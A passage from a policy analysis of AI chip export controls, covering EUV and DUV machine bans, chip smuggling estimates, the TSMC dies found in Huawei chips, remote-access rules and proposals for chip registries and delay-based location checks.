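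American law is probably enough to make TSMC and the Korean memory makers comply with export controls for some years, even if their governments are lukewarm. It is less effective against ASML, whose machines are the hardest to replace, because the Dutch government's cooperation matters more there. The law would be a useful backup for an AI agreement if a supplier state joined late or applied the rules loosely. But an agreement that depended on it would last only as long as American policy stayed the same. If China were a member, it would be unlikely to agree to have the trade rules enforced under a law that the United States wrote to restrain it.

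The United States has also tried to win more willing cooperation. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration in which governments promise to work together on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chipmaking and data centres. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch without signing, and Taiwan took part as a guest.

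Pax Silica addresses two of the pressures on suppliers. Shared investment in mines and refineries would weaken China's threat to cut off minerals, and members can hope for more reliable access to American chips. But the declaration is not binding. It creates no common control list and gives no member a say over another's licences, so it would not have prevented any of the American reversals of 2025. Its members include most of the states that an agreement without China would need, but it would be an awkward basis for an agreement that included China, since one of its main purposes is to make members less dependent on Chinese supplies.

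## Is it better to withhold the chips or the machines that make them?

The controls on China are stricter for some goods than for others. The United States will license H200 chips for Chinese buyers, and the Netherlands still lets ASML sell immersion DUV machines to many Chinese firms, but ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. States in an AI agreement would also have to decide which goods to restrict most, because withholding any good costs a supplier state money.

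The usual argument for withholding machines first is that a ban on chips works only while the buyer cannot make its own. McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, made this case to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). The argument for withholding chips first is that it takes effect sooner. A state that loses access to chips falls behind within months, but one that loses access to new machines may notice little for a year or more.

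### Five goods a supplier can withhold

A supplier can refuse to sell finished chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), foundry service (contract chipmaking), whole chipmaking machines, or the parts and engineering support that keep those machines running. The entries below are judgements and assume that all the supplier states refuse together.

| Good withheld | When the buyer feels it | How long the effect lasts | How easily the buyer can hide a purchase | Civilian trade harmed |
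|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | At the next delivery | Until the buyer makes or smuggles enough | Easily, inside ordinary servers | Firms and hospitals that use AI |
| HBM | Within months, unless the buyer has a stockpile | Until the buyer can stack memory itself | Fairly easily, as small parts or inside other chips | Little besides AI |
| Foundry service | After four months or more | Until the buyer has its own advanced fab | Through a front company that places the order | Phones and computers, if fabs refuse all orders |
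| Whole machines | After a year or more | Longest, perhaps a decade or more for EUV | Hardly at all | Chips for cars and appliances |
| Parts and servicing | From about six months | Until the buyer can make the parts and train engineers | Parts fairly easily, engineers' visits less so | Ordinary chips from the same fabs |

Stockpiles can greatly delay the effect of a refusal to sell. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and most of them used logic that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. HBM is harder to stockpile when the whole industry is short of it, as it was in 2025.

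EUV machines are harder to smuggle than chips because they are so large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. An EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and fills three Boeing 747s, so a buyer could hardly import one unnoticed.

Withholding machines would harm civilians more than withholding chips, because the immersion machines that can print AI chips also print the simpler ones in cars and household goods. China made 34% of the world's "mature" chips (28 nanometres or older) in 2023, and McGuire cites a forecast that its share will reach 47% by 2027. McGuire would restrict every machine that handles the standard 300-millimetre wafer, partly to stop this growth. That aim has little to do with dangerous AI, and an agreement that adopted it would be harder to defend as a safety measure.

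Withholding servicing has the least certain effect. Immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. McGuire thinks China could probably not keep them running without ASML. American firms stopped all support at China's advanced fabs after October 2022, but SMIC's most advanced fab kept working and expanded. McGuire credits the Dutch and Japanese engineers who stayed, but Chinese engineers may also have learnt to maintain the American machines themselves, so it is unclear from this case what a complete servicing ban would do.

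### A simple model of a denied state's chips

The number of chips a state has next year depends on how many of its present ones it retires and how many it adds:

next year's chips = (1 − retirement rate) × this year's chips + imports + home production + leakage.

Leakage means chips that arrive despite the controls. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 100 units of chips, retires 25% of them each year and adds nothing. Its stock falls to 75, 56, 42 and then about 32 after four years. If it makes 10 units a year at home, the stock falls more slowly and settles at

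10 ÷ 0.25 = 40,

because a quarter of 40 is the 10 units that it replaces each year. Ten smuggled units a year would have exactly the same effect.

The 25% retirement rate is an assumption, and a state that could not buy replacements would probably keep its old chips longer. If it retired only 10% a year, it would still have 66 units after four years without new chips, and home production of 10 units a year would keep the stock at 100 indefinitely.

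The rest of the world is meanwhile adding chips very fast. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth in sales since 2024 compares with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The total in use tripled during 2025, and a November 2026 estimate put its growth over a year at 2.6-fold. Four years at that last rate would multiply the world's stock by

2.6^4 ≈ 46.

If a state added no chips but kept all its existing ones working, its share of the world's computing power would fall to about 2% of its original level. If it also retired 25% of its chips each year, its share would fall to 0.7% of that level. Other countries' growth therefore reduces the state's share more than the wearing out of its chips does. Making a steady 10 units a year at home would raise the final figure only from 0.7% to 1.3%. To hold its share, the state would have to increase its output as fast as everyone else.

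Growth this fast is unlikely to last, and Parties to an agreement might deliberately end it. If they capped chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, a non-party would lose ground only as its own chips wore out, which would happen slowly. A state that started with 10,000 H100s and retired 25% a year would need 16 years to get down to 100, and even those could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. If the limit is that low, a ban on new chips would have to be combined with some other way of dealing with the ones already sold.

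### Does a machine sold today matter longer than a chip?

The same model can be used to compare selling 40 units of chips with selling chipmaking machines that produce 10 units a year. The machines take time to install and adjust, so suppose their first chips arrive in the third year. The numbers are again illustrative, and 25% of chips are retired each year.

| Years after the sale | Chips left from a sale of 40 | Chips in use from the machines |
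|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 | 23 |
| 10 | 2 | 36 |

The claim that machines matter longer holds here only from the fourth year. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years should worry more about the chips. The result also depends on how much the machines produce. Machines that make 10 units a year over a ten-year working life add as much computing as a single sale of 100 units, so a large enough shipment of chips could outweigh a small sale of machines.

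Servicing changes the result too. Suppose the supplier withdraws its engineers and the machines' output then halves every year, from 10 units to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The machines would make only 10 more units in total, or one normal year's output. If output fell by just 10% a year, they would make another 90. The value of withholding parts and engineers therefore depends on how quickly the machines decline without them, which nobody outside the fabs knows well.

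The MIRI draft restricts machines more strictly than chips, even for Parties, and the model supports this for a long agreement. But machines are useful only to a state that can run a fab. If China joined the agreement, few of the remaining outsiders could do much with a single lithography machine, so their chip supply would depend on imports and smuggling. If China stayed outside, its domestic production could keep growing, and suppliers could slow it only by withholding machines, parts and materials such as HBM.

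Withholding chips from China while selling it the machines that make them is a particularly poor combination. Chinese AI firms that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, and Huawei's manufacturers can then use the imported machines to meet the demand.

### What the ban on EUV sales prevented

Chinese chipmakers have never had an EUV machine. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of one to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) confirms that the ban has held since.

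McGuire's testimony gives the fullest account of the effect. In 2019, China's most advanced logic chips were two generations behind those of the leading firms. By November 2025 they were three generations behind, or five counting only the processes for which China had enough capacity. China's best AI chip had about 20% of the processing power of the best American one, and the companies' published plans implied this would fall to 4% by the end of 2027. IAPS expects China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, and it ranks withholding EUV machines among the most effective controls.

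Other measures in the same years also held China back. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, and TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei. McGuire's testimony is not neutral, since McGuire helped to develop American controls and wants stricter ones. But SMIC's costs show the effect of lacking EUV more directly. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that the firm's 5-nanometre process, which uses immersion DUV instead, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips work.

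The ban was also unusually easy to enforce because only one company made the machines, only one government licensed them, and no buyer in China already had one to maintain or take apart. None of this was true of immersion DUV machines.

### How China kept buying older machines

Chinese firms bought 15 to 20 immersion DUV machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 they bought about 90, or 70% of those ASML sold that year. The American Enterprise Institute values the 2024 purchases at $5–7 billion. IO+ puts Chinese spending on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at over $13 billion, and reports that more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese fabs.

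Slow rule-making helped Chinese buyers. The United States announced its broad controls in October 2022, but the Netherlands did not require its own licenses for ASML's widely used 1970i and 1980i immersion machines until September 2024. Reuters reported that this change matched restrictions the United States had imposed the year before. Chinese firms also bought early because they feared tighter rules, and Fortune (2025) noted that the controls at first increased toolmakers' sales. ASML can still sell immersion machines to many Chinese buyers.

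The controls also relied too much on naming specific companies. Huawei used networks of affiliated firms to get machines it could not buy itself, and McGuire says some of their unlisted fabs stand across the street from listed ones. Even listed firms kept buying equipment. A congressional investigation found that five Chinese chipmakers under comprehensive American controls were among the thirty largest customers of every major toolmaker in 2022–24. Over that period, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese firms that were closed to American sellers, while their total revenue from China grew by half.

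American companies kept some of this business. Until December 2024, their overseas subsidiaries could sell some equipment to listed fabs without a licence. McGuire puts the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China in 2024 at more than $20 billion. KrASIA reports that each still made over 30% of its sales there in fiscal 2025. It also cites an analyst who links China's rising imports from Southeast Asia to the factories American toolmakers have opened in the region.

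The controls also left a gap in parts. The United States put most Chinese toolmakers on its Entity List to stop them from buying American components, such as vacuum pumps and power generators for etching machines. Japan, the other main supplier, did not follow. Toolmakers often design their machines to take parts from several sellers, so a Chinese company could replace an American part with a Japanese one. Chinese engineers have also reportedly upgraded older ASML machines to print finer patterns, despite a December 2024 American rule that restricts the software for doing so.

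The American Enterprise Institute's figures suggest how much these machines can do. One machine can make at most about 2.4 million exposures a year, and a 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 100 once the fab has repeated its finest layers. So the 90 machines bought in 2024 could in theory print

90 × 2,400,000 ÷ 100 ≈ 2.2 million wafers a year.

Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only one in five works, Huawei needs about 130,000 wafers, or 6% of that maximum. The margin is much smaller in practice, because machines stop for repairs and most print other kinds of chip. But China probably owns enough immersion machines for Huawei's current plans. Its AI chip production depends more on how many working dies each wafer yields, on HBM and on packaging.

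That target is still small by world standards. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, which Epoch AI counts as equivalent to 2 million H100s. But suppliers face the risk that China's output could grow quickly if its engineers solved the remaining problems, because China already has the lithography machines.

### The case for closing the DUV gap

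*The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) proposes three changes. Governments would define restricted machines by measurable properties, such as aperture and how accurately the machine lines up successive layers, instead of by what the buyer says it will make. Licensing officials would deny licenses for all of China by default, so they would no longer have to search for Huawei's affiliates. Allied governments would also stop ASML from servicing immersion machines already in China that can make advanced chips.

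The institute wants controls on whole machines first and on vital components later, because assembling a machine from parts is much harder and slower than importing it whole. It accepts the risk that China could import the parts and assemble them in the meantime. If the Dutch refused to cooperate, the United States could use the foreign direct product rule, since the light sources in ASML's machines come from Cymer in California. The institute regards this as a last resort, and expects friction with the Netherlands and retaliation from China even if diplomacy succeeds.

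A technical threshold would be harder to evade than a list of companies, but it would not separate AI from ordinary industry, because most of the immersion machines China has been buying can make both advanced and simple chips. It also could not cover Chinese-made machines, including one that worries the institute, which was designed for 28-nanometre chips but which SMIC has tested for 7-nanometre ones.

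The capacity figures above affect which of the three changes matters most. If China already has enough machines for Huawei's needs, a ban on new ones would mainly limit growth later in the decade. A servicing ban could reduce output much sooner, but China has ways to resist it. IO+ reports that critics warn Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they own. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions could also face heavy penalties, and ASML's service agreements are an obvious target.

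Congress is considering similar measures in the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines. After that, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry has called this "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In early December, lawmakers were trying to add the bill to the annual defence bill and pass it before the year-end recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

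### Would wider bans help Chinese toolmakers?

ASML argues that the bill would do more harm than good. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). A fab that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its production on a worse local one. If it can no longer buy the foreign machine, it buys from local toolmakers, which can spend the money on research, and its engineers help them find and fix faults.

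Two CSIS papers provide some evidence for this. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes weak demand among Chinese customers for the more advanced domestic equipment before the controls, and a much stronger drive for self-sufficiency afterwards. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* adds that broad American restrictions made Chinese firms doubt American suppliers in general and replace them where they could. This harms American toolmakers even in products that no rule covers.

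The standard reply is that China wanted to replace foreign machines anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that this was official policy before the United States began its current series of controls in 2018. McGuire reports that Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, more than double their share in 2020. That period began before the October 2022 controls and ended after them, so the figures cannot show how much the controls contributed. Although the policy came first, the government could not make fabs want domestic machines, and the controls gave fabs a reason to try them.

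Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive said in October that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation. If they lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML, a ban on its sales to China would motivate them. But it would also leave China without good replacements for years if they are as far behind as he suggests.

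ASML also has money at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of Chinese sales are at risk. The loss might be smaller than that figure, because ASML cannot currently make machines fast enough to meet demand. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and customers who keep raising their forecasts. According to 葉, JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%. A ban would cost the Netherlands less during a shortage like this one than in a slump.

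The toolmakers' argument is strongest for etching and deposition, where Chinese firms already sell usable machines and can pick up the sales foreign firms lose. It is weakest for EUV, because no Chinese firm sells an EUV machine that a Chinese fab could buy instead. Immersion DUV falls in between. Partial controls with long notice are a bad combination, because they give the buyer both a reason to develop replacements and time to stockpile the originals. The Netherlands and the United States handled immersion DUV roughly this way between 2022 and 2024.

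This objection applies mainly to an agreement that leaves China out. If China joined, the states still outside would have almost no toolmakers that could profit from a ban, and ASML could keep selling to China, its largest restricted market, under the agreement's rules.

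## How do chips and computing power reach states that are denied them?

Refusing to sell AI chips to a state does little if it gets them some other way. Almost all the evidence of this comes from China, a rich country with many firms that want the chips. A smaller state outside the agreement would probably obtain far fewer, but it would also need far fewer to exceed a low limit on training.

Computing power has reached Chinese firms through four channels, which differ in what arrives and in who could stop it.

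| Channel | What the denied state gets | Status under US rules | Who is best placed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Finished chips on its own territory | Illegal | Sellers, and customs in transit countries |
| Front company at a foundry | Logic dies that still need memory and packaging | Illegal | The foundry |
| Foreign subsidiary | Chips that its firms own in another country | Licence needed since November 2023 | The seller |
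| Remote access | Use of chips that someone else owns | Largely lawful until November 2026 | The data centre and its host state |

If a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Malaysia to buy AI chips there, the sale needs an American licence. Some companies thought this requirement might have lapsed in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). The rule works only if sellers find out who ultimately owns their customers.

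### What the smuggling cases describe

Smuggling usually begins with diversion, in which someone moves a lawfully sold chip to a forbidden user or place. In American court cases about smuggling, a company outside China typically orders servers as if for its own use, and intermediaries then send them to China.

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China over almost three years through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. On 1 October 2026 authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers travelled through the same two countries with paperwork that misstated the end user. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on chip trafficking, notes that investigators reconstructed both cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had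 been shipped.

In the largest case, prosecutors in 2026 charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of the firm's servers went to a front company that passed many of them on. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI infers from other passages of the indictment that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the men also allegedly deceived inspectors with non-working replicas of the missing servers.

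All of these are prosecutors' allegations. The cases that have ended in an admission are much smaller. In one, a plea deal concerning the company Hao Global covers about 1,800 H100s that the parties believe reached China.

### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached these figures by estimating the trade from both the supplying and the receiving end.

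To estimate smuggling from the sellers' side, Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to list a dozen cases of diverted or missing chips, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that total comes from two unproven cases, Super Micro (141,000) and the Singapore company Megaspeed (111,000). Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false reports and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

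A rough version of the calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose that three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases:

(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000.

Epoch AI assumes that reports of this kind are about 80% accurate, which leaves roughly 153,000. It also assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion is discovered, with 25% as the middle value.

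| Share of diversion detected | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI ran thousands of such calculations with different inputs and got a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

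Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the buyers' end, multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Dealers are fairly easy to find because China does not forbid the trade. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 and the *New York Times* nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Towards the middle of those ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that bypass the dealers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's final figure combines the results of the two methods.

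Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, providing about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count dealers.

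Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A $3.2 billion gap in server trade is hard to explain by innocent differences in how the two countries record shipments.

Smuggled chips probably make up about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own production, so the share is

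660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35%.

The smuggled share would be 19% or 57% at the ends of the range. It is smaller if the total includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that total as about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which would make the smuggled share 24%. A companion estimate, based on how much computing Chinese firms seem to need, came to 2.8 million.

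Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. It grew partly because the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, which pushed buyers towards the black market. Smuggling may have slowed since, because the authorities have broken up several large operations and the US again permits some sales.

These leaks have not erased the American lead, since 660,000 H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's stock. They would matter far more under a treaty with a fixed limit on training compute. One broker in Epoch AI's list handled 4,800 chips, and on the MIRI draft treaty's assumptions, that many H100s could complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 FLOP in two and a half days.

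### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Smuggling estimates leave out one of the largest leaks, which involved dies rather than finished chips. In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made the logic die, even though TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

TSMC reported the matter to the US government. It had also found that the die matched a design it was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain, and it stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The US order to TSMC followed in November 2024, and BIS put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025.

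The teardown showed that TSMC made the die. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them, and Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated almost three million. How the dies reached Huawei and what TSMC should have noticed remained in dispute. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Even the lower estimate is very large. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two such dies and performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is

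780 × 16 = 12,480, or 0.79 of an H100.

Two million dies would make up to a million of these chips, with the computing power of 790,000 H100s, or 590,000 if a quarter failed in packaging. A single customer's orders may have given China about as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Those orders are also part of the reason most of the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 contained logic from TSMC, although Huawei still had to find high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them.

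A foundry is a good place to stop this kind of leak because every order passes through one company that has the full design. In January 2025, BIS told foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the customer is on an approved list or the chip meets other conditions, such as having fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on certain customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways designers outside the approved list can overcome this presumption.

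This channel is useful only to a state that can design AI chips, package them and obtain HBM. If China joined an agreement, few of the states still outside it could do all three.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company founded in Singapore in 2023, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and installed them across South-East Asia. It has been accused of renting computing power to Chinese technology companies. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports that may hit data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that this was not illegal before November 2026. Megaspeed has also been accused of sending chips to China, which would have been a crime.

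The suspicion comes mainly from a gap between two counts. Bloomberg found from trade records that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors counted about 86,000 at its sites, which left about 50,000 missing. Nvidia at first told Bloomberg that all the chips were where they should be. In December 2025 it added that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips.

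Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes further discrepancies that Bloomberg reported. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest chips that November. Both accounts could be true if another seller supplied the chips.

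The US government has confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed but has not announced a finding. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and federal agents visited the company the following month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The statement refers only to crimes that "may have occurred". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

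Singapore is investigating too, and complains that American agencies gave it little help. Its inquiry covers possible false declarations in server purchases, including purchases from Super Micro. Under Epoch AI's estimate, it could be that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. But two governments and the chips' maker have spent more than a year on the case without publicly establishing where 50,000 processors went, which shows how poorly anyone tracks chips after a sale.

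### Renting chips in another country

A company that rents chips sends its data and programs over a network to a data centre, which runs the programs and returns the results. Because the chips do not move, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 without a licence could therefore still rent thousands of them in Malaysia to train a model.

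Chinese firms can rent computing power without smuggling chips. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold between 2022 and the end of 2025, and some 9 million of them were commercially available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). That is almost 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, though Chinese firms rent only part of this supply.

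Rented chips are less useful to a state than chips it owns, because the host can cut off access and a state planning secret work would be reluctant to do it on someone else's machines. But the state can download a model once it is trained, and would still have it if the host then cut off access.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

An American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it, but BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is very unusual. Suppliers now need a licence to provide AI chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre giving large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

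The rule controls the supply of chips according to how the data centre will use them. It does not treat renting as an export, so much of the 2009 opinion still applies. An operator that bought chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later wants to serve a Chinese firm. Data centres that already serve such firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips.

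The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, counted across one data centre or several linked ones. Dividing by the H100's score gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100-equivalents.

That is about 47 times the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. On the draft's assumptions about how fast the chips run,

758 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days.

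A Chinese company could therefore exceed the draft's limit on training in about two weeks without renting enough chips to trigger the American rule. It might also rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. The threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese firms from training the largest models, because a run of 10^27 FLOP on 758 H100s would take 42 years. A treaty with a low limit would need a much lower threshold. It would also need a different list of customers, because the American list reflects arms embargoes and would miss most countries that might refuse to sign.

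The rule's licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

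### Objections from industry, Singapore and China

Data-centre operators must now find out who owns their customers, and they face uncertainty about both past and future services. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier services to Chinese firms contestable. The firm also says companies may want to challenge the threshold and the test for linked data centres before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. Under that test, two sites count as one if they share resources and balance work between them as a single whole. Many cloud companies run their sites this way, so an operator might have to separate its Chinese customers from the rest to know whether it has exceeded the threshold.

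Singapore's government has said it is studying the rule and seeking "trusted access" for its companies. Its position is awkward because an American cloud company in Singapore can import chips without a licence, while a local competitor needs one. Garekar writes that this could end the region's data-centre boom. The United States can reply that it has more power over American companies and receives reports on them. But the exemption also favours American business, which makes it harder to present the rule as purely a security measure. If the members of an agreement want transit countries to police diversion, they would do better to treat those countries' firms like everyone else's.

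China sees the rule as an overreach of American law and has promised "necessary measures" in response, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). If China belonged to an agreement, it would have to accept similar checks on its own cloud companies' foreign customers but would have a say in writing them.

### Registries, customer checks and inspections

Export controls apply mainly when chips are sold, so most proposed remedies involve tracking them afterwards. A registry like the one Belfield proposes would record where each chip should be. Inspectors would struggle to notice missing chips without that information, although having it would not stop diversion. Current American export records total what companies have shipped but do not show which chips are now at a given site.

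Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a registry for random return requests. The government would pick a few serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a fraction *f* of the chips has gone and the government asks for *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If Megaspeed had lost 50,000 of its 136,000 processors, the government would have had a 99% chance of detecting the loss with ten requests. If an owner had lost only 1% of its chips, the government would need about 300 requests to have a 95% chance. The burden on honest owners would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American research centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year.

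On-site inspections are also effective but expensive, and the Super Micro indictment shows how an owner might deceive an inspector who only looks at labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and checking the identity of the people who show it. Video inspections cost less, but realistic fake video is now easy to make. BIS has a small budget and outdated computer systems, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that government-accredited private auditors do much of the work.

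Better checks on customers could prevent some diversion. Sellers would search company records for hidden owners and check whether an order fits the buyer's business. Cloud companies could do the same before renting out chips, and auditors could check what a cloud company says it provides against its records. ChinaTalk argues that without a scheme like this, the US government cannot know how China uses American computing power.

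Insiders can also help expose smuggling. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously Passes Senate*, 2026). Rewards are well suited to catching smugglers because moving thousands of servers takes many people, any of whom might report it.

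### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Another remedy is for the chip to help show where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The reply has to make the return journey too, so

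maximum distance ≈ 100 kilometres × delay in milliseconds.

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there to a server in Singapore would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. Real networks add to this minimum delay but cannot reduce it.

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The owner should therefore have to produce a fast reply from the approved site. If the check only looked for signs that a chip was in China, an owner could defeat it by slowing the reply down.

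The method has other weaknesses. An unusually direct network link can make a distant chip look somewhat closer than it is, although a server near the approved site keeps this error small. Someone who controlled one of the trusted servers could falsify its measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's key could answer from somewhere other than the chip's location. The check also works only when the chip is running and connected, so it cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. A registry helps by identifying chips that have not reported for months after their sale and should be inspected.

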